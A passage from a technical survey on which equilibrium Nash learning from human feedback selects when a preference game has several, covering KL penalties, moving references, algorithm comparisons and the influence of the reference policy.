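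Chen and colleagues replace uniqueness with the assumption that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. They need it because the algorithm may have to raise a response's probability after it has become tiny, and the time this takes has no bound if the target probability is 0. In a score game with embeddings that span all 2k dimensions, their assumption holds exactly when the embeddings surround the origin. The assumption rarely holds in games with independent symmetric margins. Brandl's formula gives it probability 1/256 for nine responses and 0 for ten.

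The support of a unique maximal lottery has odd size, so a unique equilibrium cannot use every response when the number of responses is even. This result assumes payoffs are linear in the policy, so it does not apply once training adds a KL penalty. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, note that the penalised game has a unique equilibrium, and its formula gives positive probability to every response the reference policy can produce.

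Chen and colleagues tested games with 10 responses for policies stored as tables and 100 for neural networks. Both numbers are even, so none of these games could have a unique equilibrium with full support. To build a game, they drew m random policies and constructed a random payoff matrix for which all m are equilibria. With ten responses and m = 1, the random part of the construction is a 9 × 9 skew-symmetric matrix, whose rank is at most 8. The game therefore has at least a segment of equilibria, even though it was built from a single policy. With m = 0, the matrix is almost always non-singular, so the equilibrium is unique but leaves out some responses. The games with m = 0 almost always violate the theorem's assumption, but the algorithm converged at the expected kind of rate on all the table-based games, which suggests that the assumption is stronger than necessary.

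Their guarantee also weakens as the number of responses grows. With the other constants fixed, the bound on the length of the initial phase grows at least as fast as the eighth power of that number. Chen and colleagues believe the bound is too pessimistic, but they lacked the resources to test the algorithm by fine-tuning a large language model.

*Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) needs neither assumption. It studies regret matching, a family of algorithms that favour the actions a player most regrets not having used. For one of these algorithms, it proves that the players' strategies converge to a single equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game, even when there are infinitely many equilibria. Earlier work on it had shown only that the strategies approach the set of equilibria, not that they settle on one.

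## Which equilibrium training selects when there are several

If half of a population prefers a short answer to a prompt and the other half prefers a detailed one, every mixture of the two answers is an equilibrium, because each mixture wins exactly half of its comparisons with any other. Users would still get very different answers depending on the mixture.

An equilibrium wins at least half the time against any policy, so any two equilibria tie. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) calls a policy aligned if no other policy beats it. Every equilibrium meets this standard, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

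Equilibrium policies sometimes perform differently against weaker opponents. In the three-voter electorate with one indifferent voter, the policy that always picks *a* wins two thirds of its comparisons with *b*, while an even mixture of *a* and *c* wins half. In the fourteen-voter electorate, all equilibria perform the same against every opponent, because each one draws with all four alternatives.

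Win rates are still the usual way to compare trained models. Munos and colleagues had a large language model, PaLM 2, compare fourteen summarisation models in pairs. One model trained with their algorithm beat all thirteen others, with win rates from 53% to 98%, which is good evidence that it was the strongest by the judge's standard. But two models that had both reached an equilibrium would have scored 50% against each other, however different their summaries were.

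Which equilibrium users get therefore depends on the training method, and above all on how it uses the reference policy.

### The penalty and its single equilibrium

Munos and colleagues subtract a penalty from each player's win rate for moving away from a reference policy μ, usually the model from which training starts. When the first player uses π and the second uses π′, the first player's payoff is

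P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π‖μ) + τ KL(π′‖μ).

The positive number τ sets the strength of the penalty, and some papers write β for it. The KL divergence is

KL(π‖μ) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)),

which is 0 if π and μ are the same and positive otherwise. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A preference model is more accurate for responses like those it was trained on, which often come from μ, and developers may want to stay near a policy that they know to be safe.

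Against a fixed opponent, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its win rate. In equilibrium the opponent uses the same policy, so

π(y) is proportional to μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

The policy π appears on both sides of the equation, so training has to search for it step by step. Horwitz and colleagues identify this policy as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often, but not always.

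The penalised game has only one equilibrium, even if the original game has infinitely many. Munos and colleagues prove this with a general theorem on concave games, and the core of the argument is short. Suppose that π and ρ both satisfy the formula. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

log π(y) − log ρ(y) = [P(y ≻ π) − P(y ≻ ρ)]/τ + a constant.

Multiply both sides by π(y) − ρ(y) and add up over all responses. The constant drops out because both policies sum to 1. The left side becomes KL(π‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖π). The right side becomes

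[P(π ≻ π) − P(ρ ≻ π) − P(π ≻ ρ) + P(ρ ≻ ρ)]/τ = (1/2 − 1 + 1/2)/τ = 0.

Both divergences must then be 0, so π and ρ are the same policy. This holds for any number of voters, with or without ties.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, finds this equilibrium by playing each new policy against a blend of the current policy and μ. After T steps, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Halving the penalty weight τ therefore quadruples the number of steps the bound requires. At τ = 0.01, it takes about eight million steps to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01, though convergence may be faster in practice.

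### Two responses

With two responses, the formula can be solved exactly. Let a fraction 1/2 + ε of people prefer the first response to the second, and let the policy give the first with probability p. The first response's win rate against the policy is 1/2 + (1 − p)ε, and the second's is 1/2 − pε. The difference is ε whatever p is, so

π(first)/π(second) = [μ(first)/μ(second)] · exp(ε/τ).

If opinion is evenly split, ε is 0 and the trained policy equals the reference for every τ. Otherwise, the majority preference changes the reference odds by a factor of exp(ε/τ). The table shows how often the policy gives the first response.

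| People who prefer the first response | μ gives it 50%, τ = 0.01 | μ gives it 50%, τ = 0.001 | μ gives it 10%, τ = 0.01 | μ gives it 10%, τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 50.1% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 10.9% | 23.2% |
| 51% | 73.1% | over 99.9% | 23.2% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With the penalty, the probability of the first response rises gradually around an even split instead of jumping from 0 to 1, and the width of the rise is proportional to τ. If the reference gives both responses equal probability and τ = 0.01, the probability rises from 10% to 90% as support for the first response rises from 47.8% to 52.2%. If the reference instead gives the first response only 10%, that response needs 52.2% support to reach a probability of one half. At 51% support, a majority prefers the first response, but the policy chooses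 the second more than three times as often.

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash solution responds more smoothly than RLHF to small changes in the population. In their example, the combined preferences of three groups of people form a cycle. When the groups' sizes shift slightly, the equilibrium probabilities also shift slightly, while the RLHF policy switches from one response to another. With only two responses, however, the equilibrium switches as abruptly as the RLHF policy unless the penalty smooths it.

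The uniqueness calculation also limits how much a change in win rates can change the policy when there are more responses. If no win rate changes by more than δ, a standard inequality between KL divergence and probability differences shows that at most δ/(2τ) of the total probability moves between responses. With τ = 0.01, an error of 0.2 percentage points in the preference model's win rates can move at most 10% of the probability, whereas without a penalty an error of any size can move all of it.

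At τ = 1/4 with an even reference, the two-response policy nearly matches the split of opinion. A response that 60% of people prefer appears 59.9% of the time. The match is worse for larger majorities, and a response that 90% prefer appears 83% of the time. Such a strong penalty also keeps the policy close to the reference on every other prompt.

### The limit as the penalty vanishes

With the reference fixed, we can determine which equilibrium the penalised policy approaches as τ goes to 0. Write π_τ for the penalised equilibrium and π* for any equilibrium of the original game. In the penalised game, π_τ gets at least 1/2 against every opponent, including π*:

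P(π_τ ≻ π*) − τ KL(π_τ‖μ) + τ KL(π*‖μ) ≥ 1/2.

But no policy beats π*, so P(π_τ ≻ π*) is at most 1/2. Subtracting it and dividing by τ leaves

KL(π_τ‖μ) ≤ KL(π*‖μ).

This inequality holds for every τ and every original equilibrium π*, so the trained policy is never further from the reference than the closest equilibrium is.

Two more steps identify the limit. First, the policies π_τ can only approach equilibria of the original game. Testing π_τ against an opponent that always gives y yields

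P(y ≻ π_τ) ≤ 1/2 + τ log(1/μ(y)),

and with finitely many responses the last term vanishes as τ goes to 0. Second, any limit inherits the inequality on distances, so it is at least as close to μ as every other equilibrium. Exactly one equilibrium is closest, because the KL divergence from μ is strictly convex: a mixture of two equally close equilibria would be closer than either. Hence π_τ converges to the equilibrium closest to the reference.

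If μ is uniform over m responses, KL(π‖μ) equals log m minus the entropy of π, so the equilibrium closest to μ is the one with maximum entropy. For the fourteen-voter electorate, the equilibrium probabilities of a, b, c and d form the segment between (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/4). Entropy on this segment is highest at about (0.412, 0.176, 0.294, 0.118), which is close to Rivest and Shen's choice of (0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1).

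The reference determines which equilibrium training selects. In the electorate with one indifferent voter, every equilibrium gives a at least half of the probability and c the rest. A reference of 80% for a and 10% each for b and c leads to 8/9 for a and 1/9 for c, the same ratio of a to c as in the reference. If the reference gives c more probability than a, the limit is (1/2, 0, 1/2), since no equilibrium gives c more than half.

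The bound on P(y ≻ π_τ) shows that τ may have to be very small for language models. If a response has 100 tokens (the word pieces that make up a model's text) and the reference gives each one probability 1/2, then log(1/μ(y)) is about 69. With τ = 0.001, the bound guarantees only that this response beats π_τ at most 57% of the time, and with τ = 0.01 it guarantees nothing. A trained policy may be much closer to an equilibrium than the bound guarantees, but the result about the limit doesn't ensure it.

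### Why the support can't be read off

The exponential factor in the formula is never 0, so for positive τ the policy gives some probability to every response that μ can produce. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves the same for conversations with several turns. The trained policy therefore has the same support as μ whatever the preferences are, so its support gives no information about the bipartisan set or the essential set.

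Small probabilities don't reveal the support reliably either. With τ = 0.01 and an even reference, a response that loses 60–40 to its only rival still appears about once in 22,000 samples. An equally rare response might belong to the essential set but have a tiny probability under μ. Dividing by the reference helps, because the formula implies

τ · [log(π(y)/μ(y)) − log(π(z)/μ(z))] = P(y ≻ π) − P(z ≻ π).

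The ratio π(y)/μ(y) measures how well y does against the policy. As τ falls to 0, the win rates of responses in the limit policy's support all approach 1/2, while the win rate of any response that strictly loses to the limit policy stays below 1/2 by a fixed amount. Identifying the support requires either comparing win rates at several values of τ or solving the unpenalised game directly.

If μ gives every response positive probability, the limit gives positive probability to every response in the essential set. If the closest equilibrium left out a response that another equilibrium uses, mixing in a little of the other equilibrium would reduce the KL divergence, because π(y) log π(y) falls infinitely steeply as π(y) rises from 0. The limit need not be a quasi-strict maximal lottery, though. In the electorate with the indifferent voter, (1/2, 0, 1/2) gives b probability 0 but only draws with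 it.

A response that the reference never produces drops out of the game. The limit is then an equilibrium among the remaining responses, and the missing response could beat that equilibrium. In theory, a language model normally gives every response a positive probability, but training can only learn from the responses it samples.

### Moving the reference

A fixed reference leaves the trained policy at some distance from an equilibrium of the original game. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, methods with a fixed penalty of 0.001 stopped improving at a level that depended on the penalty. One remedy is to solve the penalised game, make its solution the new reference and repeat.

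This idea comes from work on games with hidden information, where it is called regularised Nash dynamics, or R-NaD. DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego, was built on it. *NashDreamer* (2026), a method for games with hidden information, uses R-NaD because it converges to an equilibrium of the original game, whereas a fixed reference guarantees convergence only in the penalised game. *NashPG* (2025) also updates its reference periodically and proves that each update brings the policy closer to equilibrium. It mentions equilibrium selection only as a problem for games that are not zero-sum or have more than two players, but a single tied pair is enough to cause the problem in a two-player zero-sum game.

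Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, applied the moving reference to language models. They prove that each round reduces the KL divergence to the nearest equilibrium of the original game and that the policies converge to an equilibrium of that game, but they don't identify which one. The paper also states, incorrectly, that the equilibrium of a two-player constant-sum game is unique. A game with two equally preferred responses has more than one.

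### Leal's comparison of algorithms

*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on selection by testing several algorithms on games whose equilibria can be worked out exactly. The first part uses six small games, each with infinitely many equilibria. Five are given by payoff tables, and the sixth is Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game with three cards. All the algorithms started from the uniform policy and used exact payoffs instead of samples, so random noise could not explain any differences.

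The main comparison is between the R-NaD and counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) families. R-NaD returns its final policy, while CFR returns an average of all its policies. CFR favours actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. CFR+ is a faster variant that gives later rounds more weight.

In one of the games, the first player's equilibria have the form (p, 2p, 1 − 3p), where the third action is safe and always yields the value of the game. Entropy is largest at p = 0.218. R-NaD ended at exactly this point and so played the safe action about 35% of the time. CFR+ ended at p = 0.275 and played it about 17% of the time. Fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly plays a best response to the opponent's average past behaviour, almost never played it.

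R-NaD reached maximum entropy in all five payoff-table games. In Kuhn poker it bluffed 18% of the time instead of the 20.1% that maximises entropy, but its entropy was still 99.7% of the maximum. CFR+ also reached maximum entropy in the three games with symmetric sets of equilibria and fell short in the other three.

To check that the result didn't depend on hand-picked games, Leal generated 180 random ones. Each adds one, two or three safe actions to a two-by-two game that has a single mixed equilibrium. R-NaD converged in all 180 after Leal adjusted its learning rate to the range of payoffs, and CFR+ converged in 162. In those 162 games, R-NaD always reached maximum entropy, while CFR+ fell below it in 94%. The average gap in entropy was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.103 to 0.139).

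In the game with equilibria (p, 2p, 1 − 3p), increasing the number of iterations from 2,000 to 200,000 moved CFR+ from p = 0.272 to p = 0.283, further from the entropy maximum at p = 0.218. Leal also tested a common explanation that CFR drifts because it sets negative regrets to zero. Replacing this step with a smooth exponential rule increased the drift, so the explanation is wrong and the cause remains unknown.

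The preference for maximum entropy depends on starting from the uniform policy. When Leal started R-NaD in Kuhn poker from policies biased towards betting, it reached equilibria with bluffing rates from 8% to 18%. As the bias towards betting increased, the bluffing rate at first rose along with that of the equilibrium closest to the starting policy, but at extreme biases it fell again while the closest equilibrium's rate kept rising.

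The choice of equilibrium had little effect on results against imperfect opponents. In Kuhn poker, R-NaD's equilibrium did at least as well as CFR+'s against all 25 flawed opponents tested, but never beat it by more than 0.0181, in a game worth 1/18 to the second player. In two of the payoff-table games, CFR+'s did better against 17 of the 25. The choice can still matter for language models, because users read the responses themselves, and equilibria with identical win rates can contain different responses.

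Leal worked alone on a personal computer, and the study does not cover neural networks or language models. The algorithms stored a separate probability for every action, which is impossible for open-ended text. The random games also share one simple structure, which explains why R-NaD was so consistent.

### What holds for a moving reference

Leal conjectures that, in every two-player zero-sum game, a moving reference leads to the equilibrium closest to the initial reference. The proof for a fixed reference doesn't settle this, because it lets τ go to 0 with μ fixed, whereas a moving reference changes μ and keeps τ constant.

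Part of the conjecture can be proved by following the policies from round to round. Let π₀ be the initial reference and πₖ the solution of round k. Each round multiplies the previous policy by exp(P(y ≻ πₖ)/τ) and rescales it. Adding up the logarithms over n rounds, we can compare the distances from two equilibria p and q of the original game:

KL(p‖πₙ) − KL(q‖πₙ) = KL(p‖π₀) − KL(q‖π₀) − (1/τ) Σₖ [P(p ≻ πₖ) − P(q ≻ πₖ)].

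Suppose some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. Then every response draws with every equilibrium, so P(p ≻ πₖ) and P(q ≻ πₖ) are both 1/2 and the sum is 0. If p starts closer than q, it stays closer by the same amount. The policies converge to some equilibrium, which must be the one that was closest at the start. The conjecture is therefore true for such games, including the fourteen-voter electorate.

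Chen and colleagues prove the same property for optimistic multiplicative weights, which uses no reference. If some equilibrium uses every response, the algorithm converges to the equilibrium closest to its starting policy, so a uniform start leads to the maximum-entropy equilibrium. The argument also covers Leal's random games, because all of the first player's equilibrium strategies in those games earn exactly the game's value against both of the opponent's actions, which again makes the corresponding sum 0. R-NaD's perfect record in those games is therefore expected.

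If no equilibrium uses every response, the sum need not be 0, and the conjecture can fail. The electorate with one indifferent voter is a counterexample. Two thirds of the voters prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and a ties with c. Starting from the uniform policy, the closest equilibrium is (1/2, 0, 1/2). But each round multiplies the odds of a against c by

exp(πₖ(b)/(3τ)),

which is greater than 1 as long as b has any probability. The odds start at 1 and never fall, so the limit must favour a. With τ = 0.1, the policies converge to about 80% for a and 20% for c. A larger τ makes the rounds smaller and brings a's share closer to 87%, while a smaller τ brings it closer to 50%.

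This happens because a does better than c against b. Although b eventually disappears, it affects the odds between a and c until then. The moving reference thus favours equilibria that perform well against responses the final policy will not use. That may be desirable, since the 80–20 mixture beats b and (1/2, 0, 1/2) only draws with it. But closeness to the starting model no longer determines the outcome, which depends on τ even though every value of τ leads to an exact equilibrium.

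Language models can produce many responses, such as gibberish, that lose to any good policy. No equilibrium can then use every response, so the proved part of the conjecture doesn't apply. The initial reference gives most gibberish very little probability, which limits its effect, but plausible responses that lose narrowly could have a larger effect.

### Which result covers which algorithm

Horwitz and colleagues point out that Nash-MD and several later algorithms are designed to find the penalised equilibrium. One of these, EGPO, introduced by Zhou and colleagues in 2025, takes a trial step before each real one to anticipate the opponent's next move. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, from 2026, also keeps the penalised game, and addresses the risk that training takes extremely long to discover a good response if the reference gives it a very small probability.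 For all of these methods, the solution approaches the equilibrium closest to the reference as τ goes to 0.

Other methods guarantee only that the average of the policies produced during training approaches an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues place SPPO (2024) and ONPO (2025) in this group. No theorem establishes which equilibrium this average approaches. The closest experimental comparison is Leal's exponential variant of CFR, which also averages policies produced by exponential updates. Its average had lower entropy than CFR's in the game with equilibria (p, 2p, 1 − 3p). Developers who use these methods usually deploy the final model, which the guarantee does not cover.

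| Method | Use of the reference | Equilibrium selected when there are several |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, EGPO | fixed | closest to the reference as τ goes to 0 (proved) |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | moves after each round | closest to the initial reference if some equilibrium uses every response (proved); otherwise it can be another one |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | none | closest to the starting policy if some equilibrium uses every response (proved) |
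| SPPO, ONPO | guarantee covers the average policy | no known result |

The results in the table apply to exact solutions in which every response has its own probability. Updating a neural network changes the probabilities of many responses at once, and training may stop far from the solution. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, for example, SPPO, ONPO and the moving-reference method all failed to converge with ten optimisation steps per round.

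Horwitz and colleagues also propose a variant that replaces the average win rate with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. None of these results covers it. Their proof that the equilibrium is unique requires the penalty to exceed a threshold that depends on this measure, so the proof does not apply as τ goes to 0.

### Choosing an equilibrium on purpose

Developers could also choose an equilibrium and design training to reach it. The maximum-entropy equilibrium treats all responses alike and gives every member of the essential set some probability. Leal writes that Balduzzi and colleagues favoured it in 2018 partly because duplicating a strategy does not affect it. If one response in a three-way cycle appears twice, this equilibrium splits that response's probability between the two copies and leaves the probabilities of the other two responses unchanged.

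This protection fails when the original responses tie, where duplicates affect maximum entropy just as they affect Rivest and Shen's rule. This is a serious problem for text because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, a language model can express one answer in many ways, with a different order or slightly different wording, and the number of versions reflects how the responses were sampled and filtered as much as what people prefer. If one answer has a hundred equally good versions and its rival has only one, maximum entropy gives the rival a probability of about 1%. Long answers usually have more variants than short ones, so the rule would tend to favour them.

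The limiting logit equilibrium comes from the study of players who make mistakes. Each player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ), and the selected equilibrium is the end of the path that starts at uniform play and follows τ down to 0. *Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) uses it for games in which players can rank outcomes but have no numerical payoffs. The paper studies 115 small-group elections in which each of four participants states how willing they are to lead and ranks the other three, which gives 66 possible strategies. In the limiting logit equilibrium of one election, a participant who is unlikely to win reports little willingness to lead, which helps that participant's third choice.

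In NLHF, the logit rule selects the same equilibrium as maximum entropy. This is because the logit formula gives the penalised equilibrium with a uniform reference, and the proof for a vanishing penalty shows that the limit of this equilibrium has maximum entropy. The two rules can differ in the elections that Gemp and colleagues study, because those games are not zero-sum. For training on preferences, the logit rule adds a way to compute the maximum-entropy equilibrium, but it has the same problem with duplicates as maximum entropy.

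Choosing the equilibrium closest to the reference avoids that problem. If several strings perform identically in every comparison, the closest equilibrium divides their total probability in the reference's proportions, and that total depends only on the probability the reference gives the whole group. Splitting one string into a hundred versions that share its probability therefore changes nothing. The rule also preserves qualities of the starting model that the comparisons don't measure, and standard NLHF already approximates it.

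The objection is that the reference then determines the outcome when people are evenly divided. Suppose half the population prefers one answer to a political question, half prefers the opposite answer, and the starting model gives the first answer 95% of the time because of its training text. NLHF leaves that figure at 95%, however many people the developers ask. With τ = 0.01, a 52% majority for the second answer would raise that answer's probability only from 5% to 28%.

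RLHF has the same weakness. Halpern and colleagues show that it multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so two responses with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other. But NLHF's supporters often present the equilibrium as a fairer summary of what a divided population wants. Shi and colleagues argue that an ideal policy should be the only equilibrium of the training game, so that training cannot end anywhere else. The penalty guarantees a single equilibrium, but that equilibrium depends on the reference policy as well as on people's preferences.

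The reference can even produce any result. Choose a policy ρ that gives every response positive probability, and set

μ(y) proportional to ρ(y) exp(−P(y ≻ ρ)/τ).

Substituting this reference into the formula makes ρ the penalised equilibrium, whatever the preferences are. For example, if 90% of people prefer one of two responses and τ = 0.1, a reference that gives the preferred response 1.8% of the time produces an equilibrium that splits evenly between the two. When τ is small, a policy far from every original equilibrium requires an extreme reference, but a moderate one is enough if the preferences are nearly tied.

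Developers can check for this influence by comparing the trained model with its reference. At the penalised equilibrium, two responses keep their reference odds only if they have the same win rate against the trained policy. If two substantially different answers to a contested question have almost the same odds before and after training, the reference determined the balance between them. Developers could then choose that balance deliberately, for example by using a reference that gives both answers equal probability.
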